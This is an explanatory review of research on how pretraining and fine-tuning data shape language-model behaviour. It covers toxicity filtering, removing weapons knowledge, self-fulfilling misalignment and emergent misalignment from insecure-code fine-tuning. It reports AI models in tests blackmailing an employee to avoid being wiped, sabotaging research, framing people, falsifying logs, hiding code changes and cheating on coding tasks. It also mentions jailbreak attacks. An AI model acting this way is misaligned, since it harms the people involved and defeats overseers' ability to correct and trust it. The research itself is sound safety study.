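| Treatment | Corpus | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
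| None | 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | Clean | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 10% 4chan | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | Clean | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% 4chan | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | Clean | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium steering | 10% 4chan | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | Clean | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% 4chan | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
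| DPO | Clean | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% 4chan | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Under every treatment, the model trained on 4chan data ended up less toxic than the clean model, despite starting out more toxic. However, steering at the same strength damaged the 4chan model more, so comparing the two at equal strength overstates its advantage. It is fairer to compare them at similar loss. The 4chan model under medium steering has about the same loss as the clean model under strong steering (2.85 and 2.88), and is far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The DPO result is stronger evidence, because the two models had almost the same loss. Fine-tuning on example answers, which the table leaves out, gave the 4chan model a much smaller advantage of about two points.

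Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of them must share directions. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with a length of one, its entanglement is

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|

where the maximum runs over all the other concepts j. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with one of them. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with, say, informal speech, pushing the model ten units away from toxicity also pushes it eight units along the line for informality. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect is three units. Steering can then be stronger before it does much harm.

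The researchers tested whether rare concepts are more entangled by training a tiny four-dimensional network on sequences from three artificial sources, with 12 patterns to represent. When one source supplied little data, its patterns overlapped heavily with others. As its share grew, the overlap fell toward the average of about 0.8.

The evidence from the language models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each attention head, a small unit that passes information between words, to separate toxic from harmless text. In the model trained with 25% 4chan text, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more of the heads were highly accurate. This shows that toxicity became easier to detect from the model's heads, but it doesn't measure how far the model's representation of toxicity overlaps with those of other concepts.

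Li and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about six toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the model trained with 4chan. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "condem", as well as "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's list includes "Gay". Steering away from toxicity might therefore make either model avoid mentioning the people whom toxic writers attack, a problem Xu and colleagues found in 2021. Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

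The 4chan models also had more training text in total, and forum posts differ from C4 in style and subject as well as toxicity. Adding an equal amount of polite forum discussion to another model's training data would have shown how much these differences matter. The researchers also tested resistance to jailbreaks, using an automated attack that searched for prompts that make a model give harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

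The largest doubt is whether the result holds at larger scale. These models were trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, so a 10% share of 4chan text is roughly two billion tokens. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.6% of C4's documents are toxic. At that rate, a corpus of six trillion tokens, about the size of Olmo 3's, would contain some 36 billion tokens of toxic text without anyone adding any. That may be enough for a large model to form a clear concept of toxicity if the total amount matters, but it may not be if the share matters, and the experiment doesn't show which one does. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right share by testing.

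### Labelling or rewriting bad text

Developers can also keep all the text and label the bad parts. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used another model to score training text by how well it matched human preferences, then trained on the text together with its scores, a method they call conditional training. In effect, the model learns two distributions, p(text | good) and p(text | bad), and a user who wants acceptable output supplies the "good" label.

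Korbak and colleagues report that labelling reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, including when they chose prompts to provoke it, and that the models did as well on other tasks as conventionally trained ones. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later account of the experiments, compares five methods. Labelling generally beat the other four, but filtering did better on a programming test, and a method that penalises the model for predicting bad text held up better when testers tried to provoke toxic output.

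Li and colleagues compared their own method with two simpler kinds of label devised by other researchers. One adds a toxicity score to each training text, and the other opens each text with a sentence stating whether it is toxic. On ToxiGen, these labels lowered the output's toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, about as low as strong steering of the clean model. On RealToxicityPrompts, they lowered it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. This may be because a label at the start of a prompt loses its influence when the text after it is already abusive.

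*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a different approach, in which a classifier finds unsafe web pages and a language model rewrites them. In one version, the page becomes a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-age child. The parent covers the original ideas, rephrases anything harmful and explains why the subject is sensitive. The developers also add synthetic documents in which a model refuses unsafe requests.

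Unlike labelling, this kind of rewriting removes examples of abusive writing from the corpus. The instructions for the parent-child version require every sentence to be safe even out of context, so a model trained on it would still encounter descriptions of hateful views and explanations of why they are harmful, but not the views as their supporters would put them. It is uncertain whether this is enough for a model to recognise real abuse, particularly abuse in coded language that a parent would never repeat.

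### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer who filters out dangerous knowledge wants the model to do badly on one subject without getting worse at anything else. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens of text. They had a language model extract technical terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. Their strict filter dropped any document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the main corpus. For the late stage of training, a milder filter sent such documents to a classifier, which approved about half of them.

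O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about topics such as virology that experts consider related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so filtering had removed the facts without making the models less able or less willing to work with them.

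*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, reports a smaller effect from filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers replaced the removed text from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples, a control that the early toxicity studies lacked. Accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly, while those for mathematics were noisy.

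The filter was less selective on subjects close to those it targeted. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, but they could choose a cutoff that avoided a significant loss.

They also found that a classifier that scored well in testing did not always filter well. In a preliminary test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions separated dangerous from harmless documents better than their other classifiers. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the models trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about dangerous subjects than models trained on unfiltered data. The test documents were written by AI models and may have been too unlike real web pages to show how well the classifier would filter them.

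*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to a summary in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), its experiments used models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models.

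Maiwald and colleagues found the same with models that learn from proteins rather than text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to fill in missing ones. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data never changed the loss on other proteins by more than 0.008, but it raised the loss on viral proteins by roughly 0.4 in the 650-million-parameter models.

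They also tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, scoring them by the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, both improved by 0.23. The gap on viral proteins widened because the large unfiltered models learned more from them than the small ones did, while the filtered models had to rely on what carried over from the rest of biology.

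Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the loss on viral proteins. In the largest model, filtering cut the mutation score by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models had predicted retroviral proteins best, so those scores had further to fall. Although the average result looks successful, a developer worried mainly about influenza would have gained almost nothing on this test.

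Fine-tuning a model on the kind of material that was removed can restore most of the ability it lost, but for language models this takes far more training than undoing safeguards added after pretraining.

### Missing facts and missing examples

A model usually can't state a fact that is missing from its training data, which is what developers want when they remove information about weapons. Removing abusive text makes a model write less abuse, but the model may also fail to recognise abuse, or later training may be less effective at curbing the abuse that remains. A model learns what an insult is and how to write one from the same documents, so deletion alone can't produce a model that understands insults and doesn't write them.

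The experiments support a mild version of this contrast. Longpre and colleagues, Welbl and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all found that models whose training data contained less toxic text were worse at telling toxic text from harmless text. The difference was usually small. Even the most strictly filtered model of Longpre and colleagues scored 75.6 on the hardest detection test, compared with 84.2 without filtering, so it could still recognise abuse.

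The evidence that such models are harder to correct comes mainly from Li and colleagues' small models. It measures how toxic their output was, not whether they would object to abuse or refuse requests for it. A model that writes politely might score well on ToxiGen and still help a user draft a harassing message because it does not recognize the message as harmful.

The contrast may also be less sharp than it seems, because recognising danger takes knowledge too. A model that has never read about nerve agents might not notice that a shopping list contains the ingredients for one. Chen and colleagues tested their filtered models' knowledge of weapons and performance on harmless tasks, but neither kind of test would detect this failure.

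Toxic and dangerous text differ more clearly in their remedies than in their harms. Labelling suits insults because the model can learn what they are and learn to avoid text with that label. But Chen and colleagues point out that a model trained on labelled text about weapons still learns the dangerous facts, and a jailbreak might extract them. Extracting insults is less worrying because most people can write one without help.

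## Experiments that change what a corpus says about AI

Before a developer tells a model to act as an AI assistant, the model has trained on many texts in which an AI lies to people, resists shutdown or tries to gain power. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that a model learns from these texts how AIs behave, then behaves the same way when a prompt casts it as an AI. Behaviour is misaligned when it goes against what a system's developers and users intend. The hypothesis fits the persona account, which holds that post-training selects a character the corpus has already described.

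Tice and colleagues take the term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Turner has called the effect "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

The hypothesis matters in practice only if the corpus shapes what a base model predicts an AI will do, and if that effect survives post-training and influences how the finished assistant acts in realistic tasks. Experiments support the first claim fairly well, but the evidence for the second is mixed.

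### Four models with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained the first on ordinary data and used a blocklist to remove most text about AI from the second model's data. For the other two, they added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations to the ordinary data, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In one model's documents the AI took a misaligned action, such as deceiving its overseers, and in the other's it did what its developers would want.

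The forced-choice test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of them from blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook on the subject.

For each article-based question, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the good choice and about as many in which it makes the bad one. The documents were written as research papers, news reports, lectures, textbook chapters and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The researchers did not generate documents for the textbook-based questions, so that they could test whether any effect extended beyond the scenarios in the training data.

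The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Article-based questions | Textbook-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook-based questions. The negative documents made a small difference on the questions they matched and none on the others.

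A base model that reads "You are an artificial intelligence" predicts how a text about an AI would continue. Training on thousands of documents in which AIs choose well makes it more likely to predict the good option. The results are direct evidence that a corpus shapes a model's expectations about AI, but the 9% does not estimate how often a working assistant would misbehave. The standard errors are two points or less, but they cover only variation between prompts. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, so nobody knows how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

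### How closely the training matched the test

The synthetic documents came from the test questions, so a large effect on the article-based questions is unsurprising. The textbook-based questions are a better test, but they aren't very different from the article-based ones. The same model wrote both sets in the same two-option form, and both cover topics such as deception and power-seeking. A model could do well on either set by learning that the AI in such scenarios takes the open and cautious option.

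Tice and colleagues also added 881 million tokens of fiction to one model's midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The fiction reduced misaligned choices far less than the 500 million tokens of scenario documents used at the same stage. The researchers suggest that this may be because most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or because a model of this size can't generalise from a kind AI companion in a story to a decision about its own shutdown. They also accept that the scenario documents may have done better mainly because they were more similar to the test.

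The multiple-choice format affects the scores too. Suppose a model chooses by position on a fraction f of the questions, and on the rest picks the misaligned option at a rate m. Since the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers, its score is

0.5f + (1 − f)m

so any habit of choosing by position pulls the score toward 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest habit of this kind, which may explain part of its 45%. It probably doesn't explain most of the gap between that model and the filtered one. On most prompts, the base models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A model that picks it 60% of the time might be choosing by position on a fifth of the questions, which would raise a true rate of 31% only to about 35%.

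The larger problem with the filtered model is that the blocklist was too broad. The researchers designed it to catch all of 230 sample documents that showed AI systems or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and accepted that it would catch much else. It dropped any page that named OpenAI, HAL 9000 or large language models, and any page that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". It removed a news report on a university's public discussion of military AI ethics, and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking. The list also included "transformer", the name of a type of neural network, so it presumably removed pages about electrical transformers too.

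The fall from 45% to 31% therefore reflects the removal of nearly all discussion of AI, whether favourable, neutral or hostile, plus some unrelated text. To measure the effect of hostile portrayals alone, researchers would have to remove only those from one model's training data, remove an equal number of neutral pages about AI from another's, and compare the two models.

### After post-training

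Tice and colleagues post-trained all the models in the same way, first on about two million example conversations and then on preferences. They also trained versions with the synthetic documents included only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the textbook-based questions. The post-trained models received the instruction "You are an AI assistant."

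| Documents added | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| None, text about AI removed | | 21.7 | 25.7 |
| Negative | Throughout | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| Negative | Midtraining only | 59.8 | 41.3 |
| Negative | Last billion tokens | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| Positive | Throughout | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Positive | Midtraining only | 4.3 | 19.9 |
| Positive | Last billion tokens | 0.6 | 13.5 |

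Adding the documents late changed the base models more, even though the late versions saw only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Unlike negative documents spread throughout training, late ones affected questions they didn't match. They also pushed the score well past 50%, higher than guessing or choosing by position could produce, so these models had learned to predict bad behaviour from an AI.

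The strangest result came from the model trained with negative documents throughout. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action half as often as the unfiltered model and less often than the filtered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found when they added text from 4chan. That may be part of the answer, but it doesn't explain why the same kind of document had no such benefit when added late. The model's misalignment rate also fell sharply early in midtraining, before any post-training, while negative documents still made up the same share of its data. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in their set-up and have no clear explanation. They trained each version only once, so the result could be due to chance.

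The positive documents kept much of their effect, but two ordinary open models of about the same size did as well without them. On the same questions with the same instruction, OLMo 2 chose the misaligned action 7.9% of the time and Olmo 3 10.2%. Both had more capable starting points or fuller post-training than the models in the experiment, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a developer with a good post-training process might gain little on this test from changing the corpus.

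Tests less closely related to the added documents showed smaller effects. On the personality questionnaire, the positive documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but barely changed the Big Five traits, and post-training removed most of the differences. The models kept their misalignment rates through further training on 1.9 million conversations about multiple-choice questions and Python code. But fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four models, including the one trained on positive documents, give broadly misaligned answers.

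### What a model loses without text about AI

If discussion of AI makes models worse, a developer could delete it from the training data, but the model would then know little about AI risk. It could not advise a legislator on the subject or help a researcher look for deception in another system. It might also handle its own training worse, because a model that finds a way to cheat on a programming task is more likely to treat cheating as wrong if it has read people explaining why it is.

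The filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered model on the dark triad traits, and its scores on the personality tests were generally closer to what random answers would produce. Tice and colleagues think it had not properly learned how an AI system is supposed to behave.

They reply that filtering isn't necessary. On the article-based questions, the base model trained with positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time with unfiltered data and 4% with filtered data. After post-training, the rates were 12% and 11%. Their positive documents also often describe an AI that considers the harmful action before rejecting it, so a model still learns what the danger is. They would reserve filtering for special cases, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when it isn't being monitored.

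Positive documents lowered the models' average score on seven tests of ability by two to four points. They also include many invented research papers and news reports in which AI systems behave well. A model that took these as fact would overestimate how well AI systems have behaved, and might pass that belief on to users. Asking the model what it would do itself can't reveal this problem.

### OpenAI's trial with a reasoning model

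Tice and colleagues' models were too small for realistic tests with long tasks and software tools. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a trial of the same documents on a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the positive documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of negative ones, and left a third copy without this extra training. One of the positive documents is a film proposal in which an AI that checks another AI's code chooses honesty over deception. One of the negative ones is a news feature in which an AI in the same job notices a security flaw and says nothing.

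All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning from example answers and reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct solutions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

As expected, of the three models, the one trained on positive documents did best on Tice and colleagues' questions and the one trained on negative documents did worst. The gaps between the models were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook-based questions. All three models also chose the good option much more often than the original models had.

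The order did not hold in seven chat tests. These included a check of whether answers followed OpenAI's published rules for its models, a set of real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception, and a scenario designed to elicit blackmail. The model trained on positive documents and the one trained on negative documents scored about the same on five of the tests. The positive-document model did better on the blackmail test, and the negative-document model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well on every test as the model with no added documents.

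OpenAI suggests that reading about misalignment makes the subject more prominent to a model, however the AI in the story behaves. Another possibility is that any extra documents would have helped. The third model had no extra training at that stage, so the trial can't separate the effect of reading about AI from the effect of reading 340 million more tokens. OpenAI also says that documents about misalignment may make a model better at noticing when it is being tested, which would improve its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

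The last group of tests was agentic, meaning the model had to carry out tasks through a series of actions. Some gave it chances to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose. Others were coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. Averaged over these tests, the three models did not differ significantly. The model trained with positive documents did best on tests about colluding with other AI agents and falsifying logs, and worst on one about checking long documents.

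The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the results.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Throughout, midtraining only, or the last billion tokens | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | About 340 million tokens |
| Ordinary text in the same stage | Half or more | None |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar in size to o4-mini |
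| Post-training | Example conversations and preferences, some about safety | Example answers and reinforcement learning, none about safety |
| Tests | Two-option scenarios, personality questions | Two-option scenarios, chats, agentic tasks |
| Reasoning before answering | No | Yes |

The training stage and the amount of text seem unlikely to be the main reasons the results differ. Tice and colleagues got large effects from late training on 500 million tokens, not much more than OpenAI used. Post-training could matter more, since OpenAI found that further reinforcement learning changed the chat and agentic results more than the documents did. A model that reasons before responding may also rely less on its initial expectation of how an AI behaves.

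But the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Where both used the same questions, they found effects in the same direction. The clearest failures in OpenAI's trial came on tests that Tice and colleagues never ran. Tice and colleagues' personality questionnaire, which was less like the situations in the documents, also showed little difference after post-training. Both studies fit the view that these documents change a model's behaviour mainly in situations like the ones the documents describe.

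### Anthropic's explanation of blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed people in a fictional test scenario. In one version, the model reads company emails showing that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's 2026 summary, *Teaching Claude why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a longer technical account in *Teaching Claude Why*.

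Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded it by accident. Other training, such as that for coding ability, might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the blackmail test the model acts alone and uses tools. They think the model reads the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go.

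In a related test, in which the model can sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still high for Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character. The source of the bad behaviour is less clear, because a model would give this result whether it had learned from stories about scheming AIs or from stories about desperate employees. Casting the model as a human who is about to lose his job would help to distinguish these two explanations.

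Anthropic was more definite in a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. It named "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" as the original source of the behavior. The Next Web (2026) summarized this as Claude doing what the stories said it would do. The technical post says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, and lists the lack of complete explanations as a limitation.

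Kutasov and colleagues tried several remedies. Most of their results are averages over three honeypots, test scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Training added | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | Three honeypots | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the ethical reasons | Three honeypots | 22% | 3% |
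| Documents about Claude's constitution, plus stories of good AIs | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The stories were openly fictional, did not involve blackmail, and were designed to show Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have, in action. Some narrated an AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. As few as 14 million tokens of stories reduced misbehaviour noticeably, whereas 881 million tokens did little in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Either the design of the stories or the fact that Claude is a far more capable model could explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter.

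The improvement from the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and models that started out better stayed ahead. This is more encouraging than OpenAI's result, but the reinforcement learning here rewarded harmlessness, which makes it easier for good behaviour to survive. OpenAI's reinforcement learning taught only mathematics, coding and reasoning.

None of this proves that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, because adding good examples can outweigh a bad habit whatever its source. The most efficient remedy was about 3 million tokens of chat in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and Claude gave them careful advice. This lowered misbehaviour on the honeypots to roughly 1%, as did 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. The chats did not correct the portrayal of AI in the corpus, so their success is not evidence that the portrayal caused the blackmail.

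The case against the other two explanations is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues argue that if post-training had caused the problem, more of it should have made models worse, but it made them better. However, the reinforcement learning in this experiment used only tasks meant to make models harmless, not the training in coding and other abilities that is the proposed cause in their second explanation. Testing the internet-text explanation directly would be very expensive, because Anthropic would have to pretrain a Claude model without hostile portrayals of AI and see whether it still blackmails.

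A capable model might also work out the advantages of blackmail on its own. Tice and colleagues wrote their misaligned options to be useful for almost any goal, reasoning that a system can't achieve much if someone shuts it down. A model that reasons well about its goals could reach that conclusion without having read about fictional AIs like HAL 9000. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model justifies blackmail by saying that if it is wiped, it can no longer serve the goal in its instructions. That reasoning could come from fiction or from ordinary planning, and we can't tell which from the transcript alone.

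Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score means less than it appears to, because Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records and hid changes to code.

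### Earlier training and conflicting examples

Two more recent experiments test how early such training has to begin and how easily later training can undo it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents, half of them harmful documents and half harmless. In each comment, an assistant guided by a written constitution responds in the first person to what it has just read. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another on the same comments only in midtraining.

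After identical post-training, only the models trained on comments from the start chose better in moral dilemmas about AI. In one dilemma, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller version of the experiment to 19 in the larger one. Comments in midtraining were enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks.

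This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues' advice that developers can add positive documents late, but their own post-trained models also did best with documents throughout training. Those models made misaligned choices 9.6% of the time on the textbook-based questions, compared with 19.9% when the documents were added only in midtraining. Tice and colleagues couldn't tell whether the timing or the larger amount of text explained the difference. Minder and colleagues kept the amount equal, so their comparison is better evidence on timing. It doesn't directly test self-fulfilling misalignment, because most of the documents they annotated weren't about AI, and the comments demonstrate an assistant's values instead of describing how AIs behave. The benefit also shrank when post-training used ordinary answers that didn't match the assistant's voice in the comments.

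In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion parameters to do an invented job, assigning ships to trade routes. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which motive to follow. When the motives conflicted in later tests, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time after training on the profit documents.

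That influence was easy to override. The charter model had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents, but when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time, down from 90%. In another version, the examples demonstrated only five of the seven rules. Training on documents about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and the gain was smaller when demonstrations of those two rules were removed from the documents.

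Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. In a different model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when the model learned the job from examples, but by only 8 when it learned by reinforcement without reasoning first. Baines and colleagues note that AI companies may use better methods than theirs. A made-up shipping job is also very different from questions of deception or shutdown. But their result fits OpenAI's, in which later training mattered more than the documents.

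The conflicting examples changed the charter model's choices, but its answers in conversation still described the rules correctly. Those answers also stated a preference for following the rules over making a profit, about as often as the answers of the model that actually followed them.

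## Fine-tuning sets: broad effects of narrow data and traits that survive filtering

A fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand examples, but it has a large influence because it comes near the end of training. Google DeepMind's informal update *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning) reports that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that skipped every stage after fine-tuning behaved much like the finished products. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating on a programming task and replies to 50,000 real user prompts. The team doesn't claim this holds for other companies' models.

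Fine-tuning sets are also more one-sided than web crawls, which include careful and careless code, and polite and rude replies. A fine-tuning set usually has one answer per prompt, in the style the developer wants, and often a single model (the teacher) wrote all the answers that another model (the student) trains on. The student's data then has no counterexamples to anything those answers have in common, whether or not the developer intended it.

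### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Researchers first reported it in February 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller account in *Nature*. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests that didn't mention security, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. In one, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy.

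As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time in response to new programming requests. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, when a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. A fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. The researchers chose the eight questions, so these rates don't estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

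In one control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example for educational purposes. That model did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that broad misalignment depends on the intent the answers imply. This fits the persona account, because someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, unlike someone who writes one for a class.

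Another possible explanation is that the control model changed less in training. GPT-4o would presumably write insecure code for a class without any fine-tuning, so those examples may have given it little to learn. If so, the control model's good behaviour isn't evidence about the effect of intent. Comparing models that had changed by the same amount would help to settle this.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adopts another proposed explanation, that fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training. This can't fully explain the effect if models without safety training show it too. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen base model, and it gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code but not on secure code. However, the model answered every question with code, so they had to embed their questions in a small web program, where misaligned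 answers are hard to distinguish from insecure ones.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had very different results. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time after training on the same 6,000 examples. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2025 study by Dickson in which nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time after the fine-tuning, compared with 0.07% without it.

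Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets. On the original eight questions, the insecure-code set produced a misalignment rate of 0.00, averaged over the models. They also used a broader test, with 3,202 items on eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, the score is

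(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a model that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it has moved half of the distance to 100%. On this scale, insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18, which the eight questions had missed entirely. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed.

The models' averages over all the data sets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. Both extremes are doubtful. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect damage. The Qwen model has an unusual design, and the training method left large parts of it unchanged. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

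### Predicting where the bad behaviour appears

Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) found a way to predict which prompts a fine-tuned model will answer badly. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity on 822 prompts from public chatbot conversations and measured how far the activity for each prompt was from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more evil answers, with a rank correlation between distance and evilness that averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. They calculated the correlation from averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, using the best-performing layer of each network, so it is probably weaker for single prompts.

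The format of the data also matters. Bad medical advice caused much less misalignment when the researchers rewrote it as computer functions that return the same advice. Across their models and data sets, the code format roughly halved the effect. Betley and colleagues had also found that format matters when questioning a model, since every model trained on insecure code misbehaved more when asked to answer in the form of Python code.

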